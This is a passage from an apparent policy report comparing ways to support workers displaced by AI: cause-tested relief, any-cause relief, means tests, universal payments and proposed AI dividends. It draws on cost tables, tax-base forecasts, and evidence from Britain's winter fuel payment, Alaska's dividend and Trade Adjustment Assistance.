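Some supporters also think wages will stop being a good way to distribute income. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, something else will have to. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make this argument more formally for an economy in which AI can do every essential task without people. Computers and robots then become the scarce input, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever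 owns them. Taxing wages would raise little, and retraining would not help much. Funding a basic income with taxes on capital, or giving everyone a share of the capital, would still work.

Their conclusion depends on AI replacing people in all kinds of work. They also consider an economy in which AI remains a tool that people use, where labour keeps a substantial share of income and helping someone into another job is still worthwhile. American unemployment is still low, so the second case is closer to the present, though that may change.

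Critics object that the money is spread too thinly, since most of it would go to people who still have their jobs. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute told Semafor that even $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year. He adds that people in the American trials worked less and did not become noticeably more entrepreneurial.

Other critics mainly want displaced people to work again. In the Miami Herald's *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards calls the idea "deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate", because it takes mass job loss as given. She would build a new unemployment programme and improve the jobs that remain, with higher wages, paid leave and free childcare. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute would make support depend on taking a job. He told Ludden that if someone lost a $40,000 job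 to automation and could only find one paying $25,000, the government might pay the $15,000 difference.

Strain's worker would do better than under a $12,000 universal payment, but only after finding the new job. Until then he would get nothing from the scheme, and if there were no jobs he never would. A universal payment would support him without a job but wouldn't help him find one, apart from whatever work other people's spending creates. The two could be combined, although few of their supporters seem keen to do so.

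### The 2026 proposals

New York legislator Alex Bores tried to avoid choosing between these two futures. In April he proposed an AI dividend that would begin only if certain economic conditions were met. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling relative pay in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. He did not set a level for any of them or say how much people would get.

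With the triggers, individual workers would not have to prove that AI displaced them. But the share of people in the labour force also falls when a population ages, so officials might start paying an AI dividend because of retirements. To rule this out, they would have to determine whether AI caused the fall, though only once for the whole country. Workers displaced before a trigger was met would get nothing from the dividend until then.

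Bores would raise the money in three ways. The first is a tax on commercial AI use, measured in tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. The second is a change in the tax code to make hiring people cheaper and investing in AI that replaces them more expensive. The third is a government stake in the leading AI companies through warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. For example, if a share costs $100 today, a warrant might let the government buy it later for $300. The government would make $200 a share if the price reached $500, and nothing if the price never passed $300.

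The warrants are a sensible match for the risk because they pay off if AI companies become enormously valuable, which is when Bores expects the dividend to be most needed. They would be less useful if AI displaced many workers while competition kept the companies' profits low. The revenue would also have to cover retraining and AI oversight. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026).

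Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would take half the stock of large AI companies in a one-time tax, without waiting for a trigger. The tax would apply to companies with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that this would initially give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

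The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people. But Maria and her husband would together get about $2,060 a year, which is 5% of her lost salary. To pay everyone $12,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion. Sanders's office also says that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. Recipients would bear some of the losses too, because a fund worth half as much would pay half the dividend.

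James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, also made an AI dividend central to his campaign. Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* that he compared the payments to "royalty checks" for the human work that AI companies had used. Knight also reports that Sam Altman has suggested giving people a stake in AI through public wealth funds or a share of computing power. Computing power would be an awkward form of relief because displaced workers would have to sell it before they could pay rent.

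These plans differ on who counts as "everyone". Sanders promises a payment to everyone in America, while Talarico spoke of every American citizen owning a piece of the AI companies. A permanent resident who lost her job to AI after working and paying taxes in Texas for 20 years could claim unemployment insurance and would share in Sanders's dividend, but she might not share in Talarico's.

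## Comparing the rules on cost and reach

At the $3.7 trillion a year that Bourne quotes, a basic income would cost far more than any programme for displaced workers, but it would also reach far more people. This comparison of the four rules assumes that each pays the same benefit in the same country.

The country has 265 million adults, about as many as the United States. In one year 4 million people lose their jobs, 1 million of them because of AI, and the benefit is $12,000. These figures are illustrative, and so are the assumptions about who gets paid:

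- The cause test pays 400,000 of the workers displaced by AI and, by mistake, 100,000 of the others.
- Any-cause relief has a take-up of 60%, whatever cost people their jobs.
- The means test has 30 million eligible adults, 70% of whom claim. It reaches only about a quarter of the workers displaced by AI, because many of them have savings or a working partner, as Maria does.
- The universal payment reaches 98% of adults.

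| Rule | People paid | Total cost | AI-displaced workers reached (of 1 million) | Cost per AI-displaced worker reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | 0.5 million | $6 billion | 400,000 | $15,000 |
| Any-cause relief | 2.4 million | $28.8 billion | 600,000 | $48,000 |
| Means test | 21 million | $252 billion | 250,000 | about $1 million |
| Universal payment | 260 million | $3.1 trillion, before tax | 980,000 | about $3.2 million |

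The last column divides the total cost by the number of AI-displaced workers who get paid, so it treats money paid to anyone else as wasted. For a government that wants to help everyone who loses a job, the cause test and any-cause relief both cost $12,000 per displaced worker, but any-cause relief would reach 2.4 million of these workers, while the cause test would reach 500,000.

Moving from the cause test to any-cause relief costs another $22.8 billion. About $2.4 billion of this goes to 200,000 more workers displaced by AI, and the other $20.4 billion goes to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

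### If AI displaced 50 million people

Suppose that AI displaces 50 million people in the year and other causes displace 3 million, as before. Each rule reaches the same share of each group, and 17.5 million more people qualify under the means test because so many workers have lost their pay.

| Rule | Total cost | AI-displaced workers reached (of 50 million) | Cost per AI-displaced worker reached |
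|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | $241 billion | 20 million | $12,060 |
| Any-cause relief | $382 billion | 30 million | $12,720 |
| Means test | $399 billion | 12.5 million | about $31,900 |
| Universal payment | $3.1 trillion, before tax | 49 million | $63,600 |

Dropping the cause test now adds only $660 to the cost per worker reached, because nearly everyone who loses a job loses it to AI. Any-cause relief still costs $140 billion more in total, but $120 billion of that goes to 10 million AI-displaced workers whom the cause test missed.

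These totals leave out the cost of running the test. Suppose each case takes an official ten hours, as in the earlier estimate, and each official costs $100,000 a year. If every displaced worker applied, reviewing the cases would cost about $2.2 billion when AI displaces 1 million people (4 million cases in all) and about $29 billion when it displaces 50 million (53 million cases). In both scenarios the test avoids $20.4 billion in payments to people displaced by other causes. Using the test would therefore save about $18 billion overall in the first scenario but add about $9 billion in the second.

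Fifty million in a year is an extreme case. According to GlobeSt's *AI automation threatens decades of workforce stability* (2025), a 2025 Senate report suggested that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years, or an average of nearly 10 million a year. Even that figure came from asking ChatGPT to assess jobs. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time, and a more drastic one in which the number rises to about 10 million over three decades.

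### Which assumptions matter

The choice between a cause test and any-cause relief depends most on AI's share of job losses. Any-cause relief costs *B*/*s* per AI-displaced worker reached, where *B* is the benefit and *s* is the share of displaced workers who lost their jobs to AI. With a $12,000 benefit, that is $48,000 when the share is 25%, $24,000 when it is 50% and $12,720 when it is 94%.

AI's true share of job losses may currently be much lower than 25%. About 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs to layoffs and closures between 2023 and 2025, and employers blamed AI for job cuts at a rate of about 155,000 a year in 2026. If those employers are right, AI accounts for about 6% of job losses, and any-cause relief would cost about $190,000 per AI-displaced worker. Employers' statements are poor evidence of cause, but AI's share would have to be several times larger for dropping the cause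 test to be cheap by this measure.

Take-up does not appear in the formula, so lower take-up reduces a programme's total cost but not its cost per AI-displaced worker reached. If only 40% of displaced workers claimed any-cause relief, it would cost $19.2 billion and reach 400,000 workers displaced by AI, still at $48,000 each. The assumed 60% take-up may well be too high for the United States, because many unemployed people there never apply for benefits. Equitable Growth also points out that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment.

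The cause test's reach of 40% is probably optimistic too. Only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit or service under Trade Adjustment Assistance, so a similar programme would have to certify 80% of AI-displaced workers to pay 40% of them. If it reached only 10%, and made proportionally fewer mistaken payments, it would cost $1.5 billion. The cost per worker reached would still be $15,000, so a government that judged the programme by that figure alone could overlook the 900,000 AI-displaced workers who got nothing.

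Evidence on the other two rules changes the results less. Take-up of real means-tested benefits ranges from 60% to almost 90%. At those rates, the means test would cost between $216 billion and about $324 billion. If the universal payment reached 93% of adults, as the first pandemic cheques may have done within two months, it would cost just under $3 trillion.

### Gross and net cost

The $3.1 trillion is a gross cost, or everything the government pays out. Most recipients would also pay tax towards it. If a household gets $12,000 and its taxes rise by $12,000, the gross cost is $12,000 but the household is no better or worse off. The net cost counts only the money that moves from households that lose overall to households that gain.

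The same distinction hardly matters for relief that only displaced workers receive. The 2.4 million people paid under any-cause relief are less than 1% of adults, so other people would bear almost all of the cost.

*How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)* (Mankiw, 2019) compares two plans to show that gross cost can be misleading. The first pays $12,000 a year to people with no income, reduces the payment by 20 cents for each dollar earned, and taxes income above $60,000 at 20%. The second pays everyone $12,000 a year and taxes all income at 20%. The table applies both plans to two people who live alone, one earning $20,000 and the other $100,000.

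| | Earns $20,000 | Earns $100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Means-tested plan:** payment | $8,000 | 0 | $8,000 |
| Tax | 0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Final income | $28,000 | $92,000 | $120,000 |
| **Universal plan:** payment | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Tax | $4,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Final income | $28,000 | $92,000 | $120,000 |

The universal plan pays out three times as much, but each person ends up with the same income under either plan. Each also keeps 80 cents of an extra dollar either way, so their incentives to work are the same. When Mankiw asked a group of Harvard undergraduates which plan they preferred, more than 90% chose the means-tested one. They objected to the universal plan's higher taxes and to sending cheques to billionaires.

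The two plans could still work differently in practice. The person on $20,000 has to claim the means-tested payment, and if she doesn't, she has $20,000 instead of $28,000. Under the universal plan she gets the $12,000 without claiming it, and her employer can withhold the tax.

The plans match only because the means-tested payment shrinks at the same rate as the universal plan taxes income. Real means tests often reduce payments faster, as Denise's did when it took 60 cents of each dollar she earned. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, a reply to Mankiw, uses a model of the American economy to consider payments that shrink quickly as income rises. It finds that they could raise average welfare about as much as the best universal payment, on a budget of only 2.3% of GDP, but people on low incomes would keep less of what they earn.

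A low net cost does not make the taxes harmless, either. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) models an American payment of $1,000 a month that replaces existing income support and is funded by a consumption tax. In the model, the tax has to rise a great deal, and employment and output fall. A smaller payment that costs no more than the benefits it replaces raises both employment and output.

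Abolishing other programmes would also lower the net cost. Cogan and Heil of the Hoover Institution calculate that a poverty-level payment to every household would cost about as much as the entire federal transfer system. However, if the payment replaced that system, people who now receive more than that amount would lose money.

### Paying by a visible trait

*The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009), a reissue of a 1978 paper by the economist George Akerlof, explains how a government can avoid some of the trade-off between generous payments and high taxes by tagging. Tagging means giving special treatment to people with a visible trait other than income, such as old age or unemployment, that is more common among people in need.

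Suppose a town has 100 adults. Ten have just lost their jobs and have no income, and the other 90 earn $40,000 each. The town wants to pay $12,000 to people with no income and let them keep most of it when they find work, so it reduces the payment by only 10 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earning $40,000 would still get $8,000. If the rule applied to everybody, the town would pay $120,000 to the ten people without jobs and $720,000 to the 90 who never lost theirs.

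If the town based the payment only on income, it could avoid the $720,000 by taking back 30 cents of each dollar earned, so that the payment reached zero at $40,000. But the ten would then gain less from working. A tag lets the town limit the gentler terms to people who have been laid off. It then spends at most $120,000, and a worker who finds a job at $40,000 keeps $8,000 of the payment.

A good tag is easy to observe, hard to fake and closely related to need. A layoff meets all three criteria reasonably well, which is part of the case for any-cause relief. Job loss caused by AI is a much worse tag because officials can't easily observe the cause. Knowing the cause may help identify greater need, since Mei and Rindels (2026), cited by Dynan and colleagues, estimate that technological change leads to larger long-term earnings losses than other causes of job loss. But officials could account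 for some of that difference using traits that are easier to check.

Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to workers affected by lasting changes in the economy rather than ordinary turnover. Evidence of such a change could be a mass layoff, falling employment in an occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job. Maria might qualify because billing clerks were losing work everywhere.

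Tags treat some people with the same income differently. In theory, governments should use many more of them than they do, including tags based on traits such as height that predict earnings. Matthew Weinzierl argues that most people also care whether taxes impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. When he adds this principle to a standard model, the optimal policy includes a tag for blindness but not for height, gender or race, much like American policy. A layoff seems closer to blindness than to height, because it is a hardship in itself. *Does more for the poor mean less for the poor?* extends Akerlof's model and questions whether voters would keep funding tagged benefits.

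### What a fixed budget buys

Paying the same $12,000 under every rule makes the broader rules look expensive. A legislature might instead set a budget and let the payment vary. If it spent $28.8 billion on the first scenario, with 1 million workers displaced by AI, each recipient would get:

- $57,600 under the cause test
- $12,000 under any-cause relief
- about $1,370 under the means test
- about $111 as a universal payment

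Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, used survey data from Indonesia and Peru to test whether targeting's larger payments make up for its mistakes. Officials in both countries can't see most people's incomes, so they estimate them from details such as the material of a family's roof and whether it owns a refrigerator. Using half of the surveyed households, Hanna and Olken worked out how 82 such variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru predicted spending. They then used the results to choose recipients in the other half, and could check each choice against what the household actually spent.

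The intended households were about the poorest third of the population. To reach 80% of them, a programme also had to pay between 22% and 31% of the households it was not meant for. Reaching nearly all the intended households meant paying far more people and giving each of them less.

To compare the programmes, Hanna and Olken added up the benefit to every household, counting a dollar as more valuable to a poorer one. If *y* is a household's income per person and *b* is its payment, its welfare is

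(*y* + *b*)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

A higher ρ gives more weight to the poor. The main analysis used ρ = 3, which makes a small payment eight times as valuable to someone with half the income. On this measure, the best programme paid only 19% of people in Indonesia and 18% in Peru. It missed 58% and 52% of the intended households, but the poorest ones it reached got much larger payments. A universal payment did worse, even though it saved the cost of targeting, which was only 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Setting ρ to 1 or 5 led to similar conclusions.

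This is good evidence that a targeted programme can make many mistakes and still help poor people more than an equal payment on the same budget, but weaker evidence about relief for displaced workers. Governments update these household surveys only every few years, and the surveys record things like a family's roof, which don't change as soon as it loses its income. Hanna and Olken also ignored incomplete take-up and assumed a fixed budget however many people benefited. In their simulations, programmes with intermediate cutoffs treated similar households differently about 20% of the time in Peru and 30% in Indonesia, which could reduce public support for a programme.

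The comparison with rich countries is also limited by differences in who pays income tax. More than three-quarters of workers in both Indonesia and Peru earned too little to pay it, so their governments could not easily recover a universal payment from people who didn't need it. The American government could do so through the kind of tax in Mankiw's second plan.

### Paying for relief when jobs disappear

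That tax raises less if AI replaces the people who pay it. Suppose the person on $100,000 loses her job and the money saved on her salary goes to a company abroad. The universal plan still pays the two people $24,000 but collects only $4,000. The means-tested plan pays them $20,000 and collects nothing, so the government is $20,000 short under either plan.

Several groups of researchers have simulated this problem on a national scale. The Budget Lab at Yale assumed that AI would raise American productivity growth to 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the results:

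| Scenario | Federal debt in 2035, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118% |
| Surge, with full employment | 100% |
| Surge, many people leave the labour force and get $5,500 a year | 108% |
| Surge, the same people get $42,000 a year | 112% |

Raising support by $36,500 per person adds only about four percentage points to the debt. At that rate, the first $5,500 would add less than one point, so most of the eight-point gap between full employment and modest support must come from people no longer working. These figures don't really support Fortune's (2026) conclusion that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if the government didn't support displaced workers.

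In other American forecasts, growth from AI would also help the budget but not repair it. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a very large rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. More than half of that gain could be lost to spending on displaced workers, longer lives, higher interest rates, an arms race and lower taxes on capital than on wages.

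Dynan and colleagues show how much AI's effect on federal debt depends on who receives the extra income. In their most drastic scenario, all of it goes to owners of capital, and debt after 30 years is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than it would be without AI. If the same income were split between capital and high earners' wages, which the government taxes more heavily than capital income, debt would be 94 points lower. Neither figure includes new relief for displaced workers. In their milder scenario, paying $12,000 a year to all 3 million people out of work would cost $36 billion. A universal payment of $15,000 would cost more than $5 trillion before tax, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

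*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) reports that individual and payroll taxes provided 84% of federal revenue in 2024. In its scenario where AI displaces 10% of workers, the loss of revenue would be like that of a recession, even if those workers eventually found jobs at similar pay. If a few AI companies kept the displaced workers' wages as profit, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to raise as much as taxes on labour do.

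Forecasts for other rich countries vary more. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) calculates how much extra growth each OECD country would need to cover the cost of higher unemployment. Australia could cover a 12.5 percentage point rise in unemployment with about 0.25 points of extra growth a year. With more than one point of extra growth, every country could cover a 20-point rise.

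But *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, finds that an average OECD country's tax revenue over ten years would be flat at best and 15% lower at worst. After paying for support for displaced workers, the government could be up to 28% worse off. The two studies differ mainly because Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues assume that revenue grows in line with the economy, while Ieong and colleagues allow income to move from wages to profits. Governments tax profits less than wages, and can't tax them at all if the company is abroad. The second assumption is more realistic if AI replaces workers on a large scale.

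The technology think tank ITIF (2026) doubts that the tax base would shrink for long. In its model, growth alone brings American tax revenue back above its starting level by the second year. Revenue would stay below that level only if labour's share of income kept falling, to about 21% by the tenth year, which ITIF considers close to implausible. Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share to fall even lower, but only once AI can do every essential task.

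The right tax to fund a universal income would depend on where the AI companies were. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that promises a universal income without taxing enough to fund it, and finds that its debt grows out of control. The United States could avoid this by taxing the owners of its AI companies. Britain would have more trouble, because much of the profit would leave the country as licence fees to foreign companies. In Wossnig's model, corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing power largely miss those fees, so Britain would have to tax the companies' British sales or the payments as they left the country.

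## Gaining and keeping political support

Narrow relief gives each recipient more from a fixed budget. But legislators can change the budget every year, and the amount they are willing to spend may depend on who gets the money. In the best-known version of this argument, *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (Korpi and Palme, 1998) claimed that the more a country targets benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality, because narrow programmes have too few defenders.

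### The paradox of redistribution

A country that targets its benefits less closely can still give more to the poor if it spends more overall. Suppose one country spends 6% of its national income on benefits and half of that goes to the poorest fifth of households, who then receive 3% of national income. If a second country spends 15% and a quarter of it goes to the poorest fifth, they receive 3.75%.

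*In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady 2023) expresses this idea as the product λτ, where τ is the benefit budget as a share of household income and λ is the average social value of each dollar paid out. λ rises as more of the money reaches poor households. If narrower targeting raises λ by half, overall redistribution falls only if τ falls by more than a third.

Korpi and Palme thought the middle class would cause such a fall. Middle-class voters side with the rich against spending when they pay for benefits that go only to the poor, but side with the working class when they receive benefits too. Good public benefits also reduce the demand for private pensions and insurance, which redistribute little or nothing.

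To test this, they used household surveys from 11 rich democracies around 1985. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. A country's redistribution score was the proportion by which taxes and benefits lowered its Gini coefficient, so a country that went from 0.45 to 0.30 would score one-third.

Countries with larger benefit budgets redistributed much more. Countries that targeted the poor more redistributed less, though this correlation was weaker. Gugushvili and Laenen (2021), in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, point out that Korpi and Palme never tested the claim about the middle class, because they lacked the data. Korpi and Palme's sample of eleven countries was also small. Southern European countries did little means testing and little redistribution,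 so including them would have weakened the pattern.

Korpi and Palme also argued against equal payments to everyone, though people often cite the paradox in support of universal payments. The countries that did best in their data covered the whole population and tied benefits to past pay, which gave better-off workers a reason to support the system. Among the American proposals, Senator Wyden's stronger unemployment insurance is closer to this model than a basic income is.

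### What later tests found

Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis for later years and found that the link between universal benefits and redistribution weakened after 1985 and had vanished by 2005. Denmark, for example, had started to use more means tests without redistributing less. Ive Marx and two colleagues then looked at 25 rich countries in the early 2000s. They found either no link or a very weak one in the opposite direction, where countries that targeted more also redistributed slightly more. According to *Benefits targeting ‘weakly linked’ to redistribution*, a summary of their work, this was especially true of countries that spent a lot.

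Jacques and Noël revived the paradox by measuring targeting differently. Korpi and Palme had judged a system by who received the money. By that measure, a child benefit paid to every family looks targeted at the poor if families with children tend to be poor. Jacques and Noël looked at the rules instead, using the share of benefits that were means-tested and the share of social spending that was private. Among 20 countries between 2000 and 2011, those with more universal systems reduced poverty more, mainly because they spent more.

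But studies that measure targeting by the rules of a benefit do not always find the paradox. Wim Van Lancker and Natascha Van Mechelen measured child benefits this way in 26 EU countries and found that more targeting was associated with larger reductions in child poverty, but not with the size of the budget. The countries that reduced child poverty most paid something to most families and more to poorer ones. Coady finds strong support for the paradox in social insurance, which is mostly pensions, but little in social assistance for people on low incomes. Unemployment insurance is a form of social insurance, but a result driven by pensions is weak evidence about it.

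Researchers now mostly agree that countries with higher benefit spending have less poverty, and that countries with more universal systems tend to spend more. But nobody has shown that the universal design causes the higher spending. A country whose people strongly value solidarity might instead choose generous benefits, broad coverage and fairly equal wages for that reason. Some countries have made up for low spending with accurate targeting. Australia, for example, reduced inequality about as much as France while spending half as much.

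The theory about the middle class has the least support from evidence. Gugushvili and Laenen report that social classes disagree about welfare to a similar extent in universal and targeted systems. In *Whose Preferences Matter for Redistribution* (Marechal, Cohn and colleagues, 2023), the views of the lower socioeconomic group were a better predictor of how much a country redistributed than the views of the middle or top group.

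Broad programmes aren't safe from cuts, either. The political scientist Paul Pierson found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut unemployment benefits and other broad programmes more than they cut means-tested assistance. Cutting larger programmes could save more money, and neither government wanted to seem cruel to the poor. A later comparison of 18 countries between 1990 and 2002 found that social insurance held up slightly better than means-tested assistance, although both fell behind wages.

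A cause test fits awkwardly into this debate because it selects people by why they lost a job, regardless of income. But it can leave very few people eligible. Suppose 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each year, everyone faces the same risk, and AI causes 6% of the losses, roughly the share that employers' announcements imply for 2026. Over 20 years, about 26% of workers would lose a job at least once, but fewer than 2% would lose one to AI. Voters who think about their own risk therefore have much more reason to defend relief that covers job loss from any cause. This difference would shrink if AI's share of job losses rose a lot.

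### Britain's winter fuel payment

Comparisons between countries can't show what happens when a government narrows a benefit that people already receive, as Britain's did in July 2024. Britain had paid pensioners a yearly sum towards their heating bills since 1997, recently £200 or £300 per household. The new Labour government restricted the payment to people on Pension Credit or certain other means-tested benefits.

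The number of people in England and Wales receiving the Winter Fuel Payment fell from 10.6 million to 1.3 million in one year, according to *Winter Fuel Payment statistics for winter 2024 to 2025* (2025). Only 13% of pensioners still benefited. Many who lost the payment could afford to, but the new rule also excluded poor pensioners who had never claimed Pension Credit.

Some of them then claimed Pension Credit. In the year after the announcement, DWP approved 57,200 more claims than in the year before and turned down 76,500 more. The extra awards amounted to fewer than one for every 150 people who lost the winter payment. Staff also fell behind, and in December 2024, when pensioners most needed help with heating, 85,600 claims were waiting for a decision, about three and a half times the usual number.

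The cut did a lot of political damage for a payment of this size. The New Statesman (2025) cites polling by More in Common in which almost 90% of people had heard of the change, more than for any other Labour policy. In a YouGov poll reported by The London Economic, 35% of voters who had left Labour since the election named the cut as their main reason. That figure may overstate how many votes the cut lost, because people don't always know why they changed their minds and a well-known grievance is easy to name.

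About half of people accepted an income limit on winter fuel payments, but very few liked the existing one. In May 2025 YouGov found that 44% wanted to keep a means test but let more pensioners qualify, while a third wanted to pay every pensioner again, according to The Independent's *One third of people back restoring winter fuel payments to all pensioners*. Diss Express reports that another 7% wanted to keep the policy as it was.

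Other cuts affecting older people had caused less trouble. Earlier governments had let free television licences end for most people over 75, and several had declined to cap social care costs, a decision that left some families worse off by far more than £300. The Institute for Government thinks the winter fuel cut went badly partly because it was so visible and came without warning. Families may not notice the absence of a promised cap on care costs as readily as pensioners notice the end of a yearly payment.

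In June 2025 the government raised the income limit to £35,000 a year. According to its press release, *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter* (2025), the change would cost £1.25 billion and still save £450 million compared with paying everyone. The original cut had therefore saved about £1.7 billion a year, and the government kept roughly a quarter of that saving.

The government now pays the Winter Fuel Payment to all pensioners who have not opted out, and the tax authority takes it back from those with taxable incomes above £35,000. A minister, Baroness Sherlock, said in November 2026 that checking incomes first would delay payments and require major changes to the department's systems (UK Parliament, *Winter Fuel Payment*, 2026). The new test uses each person's own income, so a couple with £34,000 each keeps the whole payment, while a single pensioner with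 £36,000 loses it. The Resolution Foundation's *New means-test for Winter Fuel Payments risks creating fresh complexity* criticises the sharp cutoff and the small saving.

A government that plans to pay displaced workers generously at first and add a means test later should expect similar anger. Starting with a means test avoids taking money from millions of people, but the government can still lose support. In *The Political Economy of Targeting*, Roost and Gassmann (2024) found that parents whose incomes were too high for a benefit turned against the governing party, while recipients did not become more supportive of redistribution.

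### Alaska's dividend

Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the state's yearly dividend, so by Korpi and Palme's reasoning it should have many defenders. It has survived since 1982, but legislators no longer use the formula in the law to set the amount.

Alaska's dividend formula set aside half of the oil fund's average net income over five years for residents, according to the Alaska Watchman (2026). In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money, cutting the payment from $2,052 to $1,022. A year later residents got $1,100 instead of more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that legislators have to approve the money each year, McCabe notes in *How does the PFD belong to you?* The formula is still in state law, but it isn't binding.

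The dividend competes for money with public services that its recipients also use, including the schools their children attend. The Juneau Empire reports that withdrawals from the fund pay for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, and that only the education and health departments cost more than the dividend. With more than 600,000 recipients, each extra $1,000 per person costs over $600 million.

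In 2025 Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900 per person, which would have used more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund. Legislators approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the old dividend formula unaffordable.

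Voters still have some influence over the size of Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend. The size has been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702*. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger payments in election years than in others. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division announced a 2026 payment of $1,200, including $200 for energy costs.

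Universal coverage seems to have protected the dividend from abolition much better than from cuts. Under Senator Sanders's plan to divide 5% of a public AI fund among everyone each year, a future Congress short of money could keep the fund but spend part of the payout on something else. The temptation would be strongest if AI had shrunk the income tax base. A cut would leave most recipients a little poorer, but a displaced worker who depended on the money could lose a large part of her income.

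### How trade assistance affected votes

Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to win support for freer trade as well as to help workers. Leibenluft summarises the results of three groups of researchers who examined whether it did.

In a study of the 2004 presidential election, Yotam Margalit used applications to the programme to find where people had lost jobs to trade. Voters turned against the governing party more sharply over job losses caused by foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had refused a greater share of applicants. Margalit ruled out the explanation that officials had refused more workers in Democratic-leaning counties.

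Margalit's results fit at least two explanations of the difference. The money may have made the people who received it less angry, or being refused may have made the others angrier. The second possibility should worry anyone designing a cause test for AI. If the government invited Maria to apply, made her wait and then decided that the lost client was the reason she lost her job, she might resent that more than having no programme at all.

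Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data to study demands for tariffs. Counties with a stronger record of successful applications for assistance were less likely to produce petitions for protection from imports. Refused applications had no such effect, so having a programme to apply to did not by itself reduce demand for tariffs.

Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties where officials approved more applications gave Donald Trump a smaller share of the vote in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election. The effects were statistically significant but modest. Trump had campaigned against trade deals, so this result fits the other two studies.

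All three studies compared places, so they can't show that the people who received assistance were the ones who voted differently. Workers' relatives and neighbours may have reacted too. Counties with high approval rates may also have had stronger unions or better-organised employers, which could affect votes in other ways. But part of the difference in approvals came from which investigator happened to get a case, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the approvals themselves affected votes.

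If workers react to AI in the same way, reliable relief might reduce demands to restrict the technology. But the programme reached so few of the people hurt by trade that its total effect on national politics was probably small. AI relief would be unlikely to have a larger effect if its test of whether AI caused a job loss excluded most applicants.

### What people want when technology takes the job

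Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik tested whether the cause of a layoff changes what people want the government to do. In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), they gave Americans made-up news stories about workers losing their jobs and varied the cause between new technology, weaker demand, bad management and a move abroad. Participants then chose whether the government should do nothing, compensate the workers or restrict imports.

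In one experiment, people who read about layoffs wanted the government to do more, mostly by restricting imports, especially when the jobs had gone to a poorer country. Support for compensating the workers rose only when the layoffs were blamed on bad management, not when they were blamed on technology, perhaps because people saw technological change as nobody's fault. The experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, and opinion may have changed now that voters can name the companies that build the technology.

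People whose own jobs are at risk might be expected to feel differently. The evidence on this depends on which policy researchers ask about:

- Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. People in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more likely to favour redistribution, and the link was stronger among those on higher incomes, who had more to lose.
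- Dermont and Weisstanner (2020), in *Automation and the Future of the Welfare State*, asked the same question about basic income. They found no greater support among Europeans whose jobs were at higher risk.
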